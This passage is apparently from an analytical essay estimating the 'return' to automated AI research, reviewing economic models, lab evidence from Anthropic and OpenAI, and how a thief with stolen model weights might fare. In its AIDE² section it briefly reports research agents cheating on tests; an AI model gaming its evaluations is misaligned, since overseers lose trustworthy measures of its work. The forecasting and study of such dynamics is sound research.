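The survey could improve the estimate of compute's weight, but it probably could not establish whether there is a ceiling. In Davidson's example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0, a difference too small for a manager to judge. With a thousand times the labour, the speed-up is about 5-fold at ρ = −0.4 and 32-fold at ρ = 0. A company could test something close to that by giving two teams the same chips for experiments but giving one team vastly more AI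 researchers.

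## Is a return above one enough, and is it necessary?

Even if experiments that need less compute keep the return above one on a fixed stock of chips, the loop could still slow down. The law of motion assumes that AI does every part of the research, that any number of AI researchers can work usefully at once, that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, and that software can keep improving forever. It also leaves out chip-making, which might sustain an acceleration that software alone could not.

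### Cheaper AI researchers and the tasks only people can do

Under the law of motion, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks, each of which AI either can or cannot do. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for neglecting another.

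In this model, AI progress helps research by raising efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference compute yields on the tasks AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do.

If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more and more work done on the automated tasks and then waits for people to do the rest. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output, which no number of AI researchers can exceed:

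L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. The ceiling is about 6 times the output of the human staff without AI when AI can do half the tasks, about 370 times at 90%, and about 130,000 times at 99%. These multiples are calculated from his formula. The ceiling is proportional to L, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's research staff has a tenth of the leader's ceiling until AI takes over more tasks.

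If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks and can't run any more AI researchers. Efficiency gains act like population growth in ordinary economic models. Without them, the number of researchers stays constant, and research slows as ideas get harder to find.

Efficiency and capability progress therefore have separate returns. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in input. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above one, and the smaller return determines how fast.

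Tadepalli had to estimate the capability return indirectly, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. He used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. He assumed a model can do every task shorter than its horizon, and used human completion times on 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. He then counted only 46% of the horizon's growth, the share an earlier study attributed to software, because the number of chips does not grow in a software-only loop.

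The capability return is 3.45 at his baseline values, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The median across his simulated draws is lower, 2.01, because he let several inputs vary much further below their baseline values than above them.

Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulation's draws. Only the efficiency return falls short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in 7%, and in all of these cases the acceleration doesn't happen. The efficiency return, which is the usual measure, is therefore above one in 56% of draws, and that was enough for the acceleration in about seven in eight of those draws.

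Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. The loop accelerates in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% is the share of draws that accelerate when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He warns against reading it as the probability of a software-only acceleration, because he thinks the historical data are too noisy to support a precise probability. Including experiment compute, which his model omits, would lower the share. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, and it assumes AI never takes over the last human tasks.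 Changing either assumption could raise the share.

The capability return may be less certain than its baseline value suggests. Ord points out that a system could in principle have an infinite time horizon on METR's test, meaning it could reliably do the kinds of tasks in the test at any length, and still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from few examples. If the last research tasks that only humans can do are hard for reasons other than their length, a longer horizon will automate fewer of them than Tadepalli assumes.

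### How many researchers can work at once

The duplication parameter λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, but it has the same value whether there are a hundred researchers or a hundred billion. Under that assumption, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that adding researchers could speed up research without limit. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes that parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up and recombining research, limits how much of it can usefully happen at once. He gives Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents as an example of this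 technology.

More chips would not remove the ceiling. Some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. A laboratory could not skip the search by trying every possible model, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

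Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, the usual result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

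In a simple version of Trammell's limit, a small change in one parameter can determine whether software progress accelerates. Suppose the binding limit is the number of researchers who can work usefully at once, and that this number doubles p times for each doubling of software efficiency. Progress then accelerates only if p times the return is above one. With a return of 1.2, that product is 1.08 if p is 0.9 and 0.96 if p is 0.8. This calculation simplifies Trammell's argument and does not appear in his article.

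A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once could help a thief with few chips. If the limit is 100,000 and the leader can run a million, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run just as many useful researchers. The leader could still use its spare chips to run more experiments, so the thief would catch up only in research labour. The thief would also need the software that coordinates the agents, which is not part of the weights.

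Nobody knows whether the ceiling is low enough to matter. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because each new copy starts with the same knowledge and can read the same logs. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He thinks investment in fine-tuning should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

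He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The experiment would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that number. Historical growth rates cannot show this, because human research teams have never grown as quickly as a population of AI researchers could.

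### The time each loop takes

The law of motion is a continuous equation, in which a slightly better model immediately does slightly better research. In practice, someone has to build, train and deploy the better model first. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term from the study of population growth and disease.

If every loop takes at least a month, only a limited number of loops fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of progress. Software can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't reach infinity by a particular date. That would require the times of all the successive loops to add up to a finite total, however large the gain from each loop. Loops that take 1 month, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on will all finish within 2 months. Loops that take 1 month, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on will not all finish by any date, because the sum of those fractions has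 no limit.

Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and all the doublings finish within four years. This result depends on each loop taking less time than the last, and Solomonoff's toy model leaves out the minimum time needed to design and produce a new generation of chips.

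AI research contains loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same, so he thinks there is probably a minimum loop time for progress that matters.

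In an acceleration, he expects growth to start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop is as short as it can get, growth could settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate until software nears its limits.

A minimum loop time changes what a stolen model is worth. The table shows the earlier example of a thief with a fourfold lead over an unaided, fully automated programme with the same chips. The return is 1.2 and λ is 1. One unit of time is how long the unaided programme's first doubling takes, and in the last two columns each loop takes exactly one unit.

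| Time since the theft | Continuous loop | Fixed loop time, growing gains | Fixed loop time, equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 38 | 9.3 | 4 |
| 10 | – | 61 | 4 |

*Thief's software efficiency, as a multiple of the unaided programme's. Calculated from the law of motion. The dash falls after the date at which the equation sends software to infinity.*

In the third column, each loop adds what the law of motion would add if progress stayed at its starting pace for the whole loop. The lead still compounds, but much more slowly than in the continuous equation, and nothing becomes infinite. In the last column, every loop multiplies software by the same factor, so the thief's lead stays fourfold. Ord finds this constant factor quite plausible once the loop reaches its minimum time.

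Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a model with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the gain in research productivity from better AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. As in the law of motion, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing the threshold. The loop time doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast a small advantage can grow.

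That maximum rate is ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the loop time. Burtsev uses a loop time of half a year in his main scenarios. If R is 1.2, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double, say from 5% to 10%, however much research the laboratory does. If R is 2, it can double every six months. If R is 1.2 and the loop time is one month, doubling takes at least about 3.8 months. These doubling times are calculated from his formula. If a model is stolen just after the threshold is crossed, its value might therefore compound too slowly to notice for a long time.

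Neither paper estimates the quantity that would settle this for a real laboratory. Burtsev assumes the strength of the feedback, and Ord recommends that leading companies report their loop times. Ord also warns that measuring a return above one over a limited period cannot prove that progress will run away, because the return may change later. For example, if monthly growth rates went from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, progress would be speeding up, but software would still never reach infinity.

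### How much room software has left

No algorithm can get the work of a top human expert out of a pocket calculator, so software must have some ceiling. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden assume that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI fully automates AI research. With each factor of ten, a given amount of training achieves what previously took ten times as much.

They reach that range by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations by one estimate, and they suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28. The gap is 4 factors of ten, which they widen to a range of 2 to 6 because both figures are uncertain.

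Davidson and Houlden then estimate how much better than a human brain a learning system could be. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, and more data might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better-chosen and better-presented material, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, and closer cooperation between copies would add more. Together these gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten, which Davidson and Houlden reduce to between 4 and 10 because some may overlap.

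They acknowledge that this is largely guesswork. The biggest improvement they found in the historical data was a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years. They cite sceptics who doubt that a software-only acceleration would last beyond a tenfold gain.

Because their model lowers the return evenly to zero at the ceiling, a return that starts at their median of 1.2 falls below one after a sixth of the distance. Software would by then have improved tenfold if the ceiling is 6 factors of ten away, about 70-fold if it is 11 away, and about 460-fold if it is 16 away. At a starting return of 1.07 and a ceiling 11 factors away, the point comes after only about a fivefold improvement. (These figures are calculated from their rule.)

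The thief's fourfold lead therefore grows for a while and then shrinks. With a starting return of 1.2, a ceiling 11 factors of ten away and λ at 1, it reaches about 7-fold after five units of time, falls to about 3-fold after ten and to 1.3-fold after twenty. Davidson and Houlden themselves assume that doubling the AI researchers raises the pace by only about 23%, because of duplicated work and limited experiments. With that assumption, the lead never exceeds about 4.7-fold, and is back at fourfold after about ten and a half units. On their median figures, software efficiency first doubles in about eleven days, so this would take roughly four months. (These are also calculations, not results they report.)

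In that example, a starting return of 1.2 is technically enough for the advantage to compound, but it makes little practical difference. A starting return of 2.4 matters more, because with the same ceiling the return stays above one until software has improved by more than 6 factors of ten.

A temporary acceleration can still be large. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates include runs in which the return starts below one.

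The ceiling may differ between developers and change over time. Ord notes that the best possible neural network may perform far worse than another kind of algorithm could on the same chips, and that an acceleration might stall earlier because of limits in the AI it began with. In Burtsev's model, the ceiling is specific to a research approach. As software nears it, research gets harder so quickly that the reproduction number falls below one, but a scientific breakthrough can raise the ceiling and restart the acceleration. The advantage from a theft could then grow again years after it seemed to have faded.

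### What a return below one still allows

How fast the loop starts matters, as well as whether it speeds up. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Their evidence includes researchers' guesses, which imply a speed-up of 10 to 28 times depending on how the question was put, and a simple economic model that gives 15. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

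An eightfold start does not depend on the return being above one. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year and many of the same dangers. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below one throughout, but feedback still shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to 21, and to much more capable AI from 96 years to 74. He chose the numbers for illustration, not as forecasts.

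Several research programmes can also accelerate together when none of them would alone. Burtsev describes laboratories that learn from each other's improvements, so an advance at one raises productivity at another, whose own advances then help the first. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and gain another 0.3 from the other's progress. Their joint number is 1.1, so progress across the pair accelerates.

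Theft normally runs in one direction. If the thief gains 0.3 from the leader but the leader learns nothing in return, the joint number stays at 0.8. Both examples are calculated from Burtsev's formula. The result would change if the thief published its improvements or the leader stole them.

### Loops that run through chips

The software-only calculation holds chips fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds that each feedback loop would accelerate if people did nothing to slow it down.

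| Loop | What AI improves | Odds that this loop accelerates alone | Odds together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, training data, tools around the model | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | chip designs and the machines that make chips | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | factories, built by AI and robots | about 80% | about 90% |

*Forethought's odds, leaving out regulation and other human bottlenecks.*

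The odds rise because Forethought adds up the returns of all the loops. A software return of 0.8 is below one by itself, but a return of 0.5 from chip technology would bring the total to 1.3.

For chip technology, Forethought starts from an estimate that the field's efficiency doubled about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. It lowers this to 3 to count only the contribution of human thinking, doubles it because better chips also allow more capable models, and then reduces it to about 4 to account for easy improvements running out. The odds of only 65% look low for a return of 4, but they partly reflect warnings from chip experts that the current technology is approaching its physical limits.

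The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, which gives a return of about one before counting any improvement in the robots. Scarce materials could lower the return, although better methods have usually made up for scarcity. Forethought calls the article a rough research note and expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. If extra computing power does little to make AI more intelligent, both chip loops weaken.

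*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts such loops into a single economic model. Research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this as long as automation spreads quickly enough.

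The six-year figure comes from a simple simulation, and Ord's argument about loop times also applies to it. The simulation's useful result is that a little automation outside software can matter a great deal, so a software return somewhat below one does not rule out an acceleration across the wider economy.

A thief with only the weights and some chips has only the software loop. It can ask the stolen model to design a better chip, but it gains no computing power until a factory makes that chip. Without access to a factory, it loses most of the benefit of the chip-technology loop and all of the benefit of the chip-production loop. A leading AI company may not own factories either, but it can buy each new generation of chips.

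Suppose the software return is 0.8 for both sides, and chip-making adds 0.5 for the leader. The leader's progress then accelerates while the thief's slows down, even though both have the same model. The leader's new chips also lower the compute ratio κ, which widens the gap further.

China would be in an intermediate position as a thief because it has its own chip designers and factories. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI computing power to fall further behind Nvidia's, and the chip loops could reverse that only if AI helped China close the manufacturing gap, which would probably take years. New chip designs take much longer to reach data centres than new algorithms do, so the software return and each side's existing chips would matter most in the first months after a theft.

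## Does the recent speed-up at the labs reveal the return?

The leading laboratories improved their models faster in 2026 than before, while AI did a growing share of the research. That alone does not show a return above one, because more research input raises the pace whatever the return is. If AI quadruples a laboratory's research input within a few months and λ is 0.5, the pace of software progress doubles whether the return is 0.5 or 2. If research input then stays constant, the next doubling of software efficiency halves the pace at a return of 0.5 but lowers it by only 16% at a return of 2.

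Labs keep hiring people, buying chips and handing more work to AI. Each of these can shorten the time software takes to double even when the return is well below one. A return above one would show up as a run of doublings that keep getting shorter while the numbers of chips and people stay fixed, and no lab has published such a run.

Some of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR points out that some people use the term whenever better models help to improve models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The laboratories' reports from 2026 leave little doubt that better models are helping to improve models.

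### What a doubled pace at Anthropic implies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3, and METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

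In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI is helping researchers. Models improve through larger training runs and better software. If training runs grew no faster than before, software must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, the pace of software improvement rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied research labour by four to nine.

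That multiple is only enough to start the faster pace. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to hold that pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift has reached a factor of about 10, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

The return determines how much more labour is needed to sustain the faster pace, so we can estimate it from these figures. Suppose software used to improve by 0.92 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure, and then improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It would now be one doubling ahead of its old trend. Reaching the faster pace required a labour uplift of 6.25. If the uplift has since risen to 12, it has grown by 0.94 doublings, and dividing one doubling of software by 0.94 gives a return of about 1.1. This is the return to labour alone. With a fixed stock of chips, it has to exceed one for the advantage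 to compound, unless better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

| Pace of software progress, as a multiple of the old pace | Uplift needed to start it | Return if the uplift is now 10 | Return if it is now 12 | Return if it is now 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

*Return to research labour implied by six months at the faster pace. Calculated from the law of motion and Cotra's assumptions, not reported in her article.*

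The results run from 0.29 to 8.7, and assuming three months instead of six would halve all of them. The uplift is also poorly known. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa estimated in an entry in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Staff impressions and counts of merged code are too imprecise for this calculation, which requires knowing the uplift to within perhaps 10 or 20%.

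*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: from better models to more research labour, from more labour to more total research effort, and from more effort to better models. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up is strong evidence about the first link, because labour grew much more than he would have expected from the improvement in the models. It is weak evidence about the second. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but the pace could still hit a ceiling at several times today's.

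Davidson also points out that anyone who doubts AI supplied much extra labour has to explain the faster progress in some other way, such as faster hiring, more experiment compute or a higher yield from the same effort. A higher yield would suggest a higher return. Overall, he thinks the evidence makes an accelerating loop more likely, but says it "could still go either way".

The yield could also have risen because of a single new technique. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started by a pseudonymous writer in 2024, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The commenter questions whether the second speed-up needs a new explanation, since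 it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

Epoch AI also found that several capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The one index that did not accelerate comes from a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

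If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster pace came from a step that a company takes only once, and dividing that progress by research input would give a return too high to apply to later work. METR disagrees, based on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. OpenAI's steady pace after 2024 supports the idea of a one-time step, but only for OpenAI, and at a time when AI contributed little to research.

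### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure in shared safety standards. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

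According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At a loss of 0.99, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, which rises to 47% at 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The usual scaling laws would predict a slowdown, since each further increase in computing lowers the loss by less. Other ways of fitting the trend put the recent fall at four to ten times the earlier rate, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår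 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The size of the break depends partly on how little the loss changed before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The sample of unseen text was small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have shifted the figures.

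The formula for the return needs software efficiency. To convert loss into efficiency, a researcher would have to know how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new loss. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that, readers can't tell whether a lower loss came from a better algorithm or a larger training run.

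### Why other measures show no break

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on 4 December. Its chief science officer published the curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also discusses the measure's drawbacks. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels are not comparable.

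Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and METR's own, show no matching break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. The researchers hypothesise that OpenAI made most of its progress this way before 2026 and more of it through pretraining afterwards, which would produce a break in the loss but not in the scores.

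Other evidence supports its first half. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their score on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models, so about half of the progress came from something that pretraining loss doesn't measure. He got similar results with ordinary web text and with code, which makes it less likely that the choice of code distorted OpenAI's curve.

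A sevenfold faster fall in loss is therefore not a sevenfold faster improvement in AI, and it could have several causes.

The commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements together, and use chips it had been unable to use before, in a few successively larger training runs. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. The commenter does not claim to be certain, but calls this the null hypothesis to beat.

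This account fits the flat stretch before the break. It also fits Anthropic's less distinct break, because a company that kept improving its pretraining would have a smaller backlog to release. It does not explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. Larger runs or AI-driven research could explain that, but the curves are not enough to distinguish between them.

The explanations have different implications for the return. If OpenAI released a backlog, the research was done in 2024 and 2025, so dividing 2026's progress by 2026's research input would overstate the return. If larger training runs lowered the loss, the improvement came from chips, which a software-only loop holds fixed. If AI drove the research, that would show that the loop exists, but nobody could calculate its strength from the loss alone.

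If the backlog explanation is right, the loss should go back to falling more slowly once the old ideas and spare chips run out. If it keeps falling at the 2026 rate or faster without faster growth in computing, AI-driven research becomes the more likely cause.

Better training data may also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI researchers can filter and rewrite existing text, but some of the data gains came from collecting more text, which a fixed laboratory may not be able to repeat indefinitely. Patel and Han used far less computing than a leading laboratory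 does, so the proportions may differ there.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Contests and controlled tests avoid some of these problems because their rules fix how progress is measured. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. In April 2026, METR separated the contributions of humans and AI agents to the contest's records. The contest is useful for measuring returns because every timed run uses the same eight chips, so each record directly measures software efficiency. Its weakness is that contestants can use any amount of labour and any number of chips between records, and the contest doesn't count either input.

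The speedrun also has problems as evidence about AI's research ability. An agent may have learned a winning idea from published code or papers, and the list of records leaves out failed attempts. The model has only 124 million parameters, so a method that trains it faster might do nothing for a frontier model.

A system called AIDE² comes closer to a closed loop. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). An AI research agent consists of a language model and surrounding code that determines what the agent tries next, what it remembers and when it stops. In AIDE², one agent rewrites another agent's code and tests each rewrite on a set of AI research tasks, with the same budget each time. It keeps the rewrite if the score on hidden data improves. The underlying language models stay the same.

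In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The best new agent matched or beat the human-built one on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. Gains from cheating on the tests would probably not have carried over in this way, and the agents cheated less on a separate set of tasks as the run went on.

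The improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. After the first two, an accepted rewrite took about 16 attempts on average, which is consistent with easy ideas running out. This slowdown does not indicate a return below one, because the same human-built agent proposed every rewrite. Improvements in the agent under test never made the search better, so the run resembles a laboratory with a fixed staff, whose progress normally slows whatever the return is. The scores also have no natural unit in which to count doublings.

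When Srikanth and colleagues put one of the improved agents in charge of the rewriting, it kept finding improvements. They could not tell whether it was better at this than the human-built agent, because the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much. That comparison is the one that matters for the return, because a self-improving loop needs agents that are better at AI research to be better at improving agents too. AIDE² shows that its agents became better at AI research, but does not establish that they became better at improving agents.

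### The most uncertain link

METR's note identifies the same gap at the scale of a whole laboratory. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the most uncertain relationship is how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress. This relationship combines Davidson's first two links with the difficulty of finding new ideas, so a measured speed-up shows only their joint effect over the period.

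Even strong feedback might not last. Cunningham and colleagues consider shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments. They also consider whether AI might learn skills specific to AI research without becoming much more capable elsewhere, or find algorithms with similarly narrow benefits. According to METR's summary, the evidence is not overwhelming for any of these limits, and an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible. The paper's numerical estimates are a loose first draft.

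The paper gives the laboratories a specific wish list of facts to publish. The equations in the previous sections indicate which facts would narrow the return most:

- the computing needed to train and run models at a fixed level of ability, measured on the same tests over time;
- research labour, with AI's contribution expressed in human terms instead of lines of code;
- the chips used for experiments, separate from those that run AI researchers;
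- the dates of the research behind each released improvement, so that a backlog does not pass for a faster pace.

Labs have published parts of the first two, but they have a commercial reason to withhold the rest. Anthropic, for example, said its redactions to METR's report were aimed at information that could help other developers catch up.

### Measuring the return directly

Experiments could help settle what the laboratories' records leave uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would measure how much the pace of progress depends on each. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to growing numbers of AI agents, which would show where extra agents stop helping. Neither experiment would give the return by itself, because both mainly measure λ and the return also depends on β.

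The same set-up can measure both parts. Suppose several teams of AI agents work on the same problem with the same chips for experiments, and a team with four times as many agents progresses twice as fast. Then λ is 0.5, which already includes the effect of any shortage of experiment compute at that scale. To measure the other part, one team continues for several doublings of software efficiency with its number of agents fixed.

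If its pace falls by 29% with each doubling, β is also 0.5 and the return is one. A fall of 20% would put the return at about 1.6, and a fall of 40% at about 0.7. If adding agents stops raising the pace beyond a certain team size, λ and the return both drop to zero at that point. These thresholds follow from the law of motion, not from either proposal.

A more direct test would have agents look for software improvements on a fixed set of chips, without human help. After each improvement, the experimenters would run the agents on the better software, and they would time each doubling. The return would be above one if successive doublings took less time and below one if they took more. With λ at 1, the sixth doubling would take about 2.4 times as long as the first at a return of 0.8, and about 0.56 times as long at a return of 1.2. With λ at 0.5, these ratios would be about 1.5 and 0.75.

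These differences are large enough to detect if the experimenters can repeat the run. Returns near Tadepalli's estimate would be much harder to tell apart. With λ at 1, the sixth doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the first if the return is 1.07, and 1.3 times as long if it is 0.93. In a single run, one lucky early idea could easily hide that difference.

Tests on small problems can also understate or overstate the return. A small training task may have little room left for improvement after five doublings, so its return would fall sooner than a frontier laboratory's. Agents may also make quick early progress by reusing published ideas, which would make the return look higher than it is for new research. A closed-loop test on a large model would avoid much of this, but only a leading developer could afford it.

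A return below one for the agents of 2026 would not rule out a higher return for later agents. More capable models may need far fewer experiments to judge ideas, or may reason their way to methods that today's models find only by trial and error. The test would have to be repeated with each generation of models, and a thief who stole a later model could face a different return from the one measured for an earlier model.

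## Could the thief's return differ from the leader's?

In the standard models, a thief and a leader who run the same AI have the same return. The conditions for accelerating progress derived by Tadepalli and by Whitfill and Wu do not include the number of people or chips, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips progresses more slowly, but its return is no lower.

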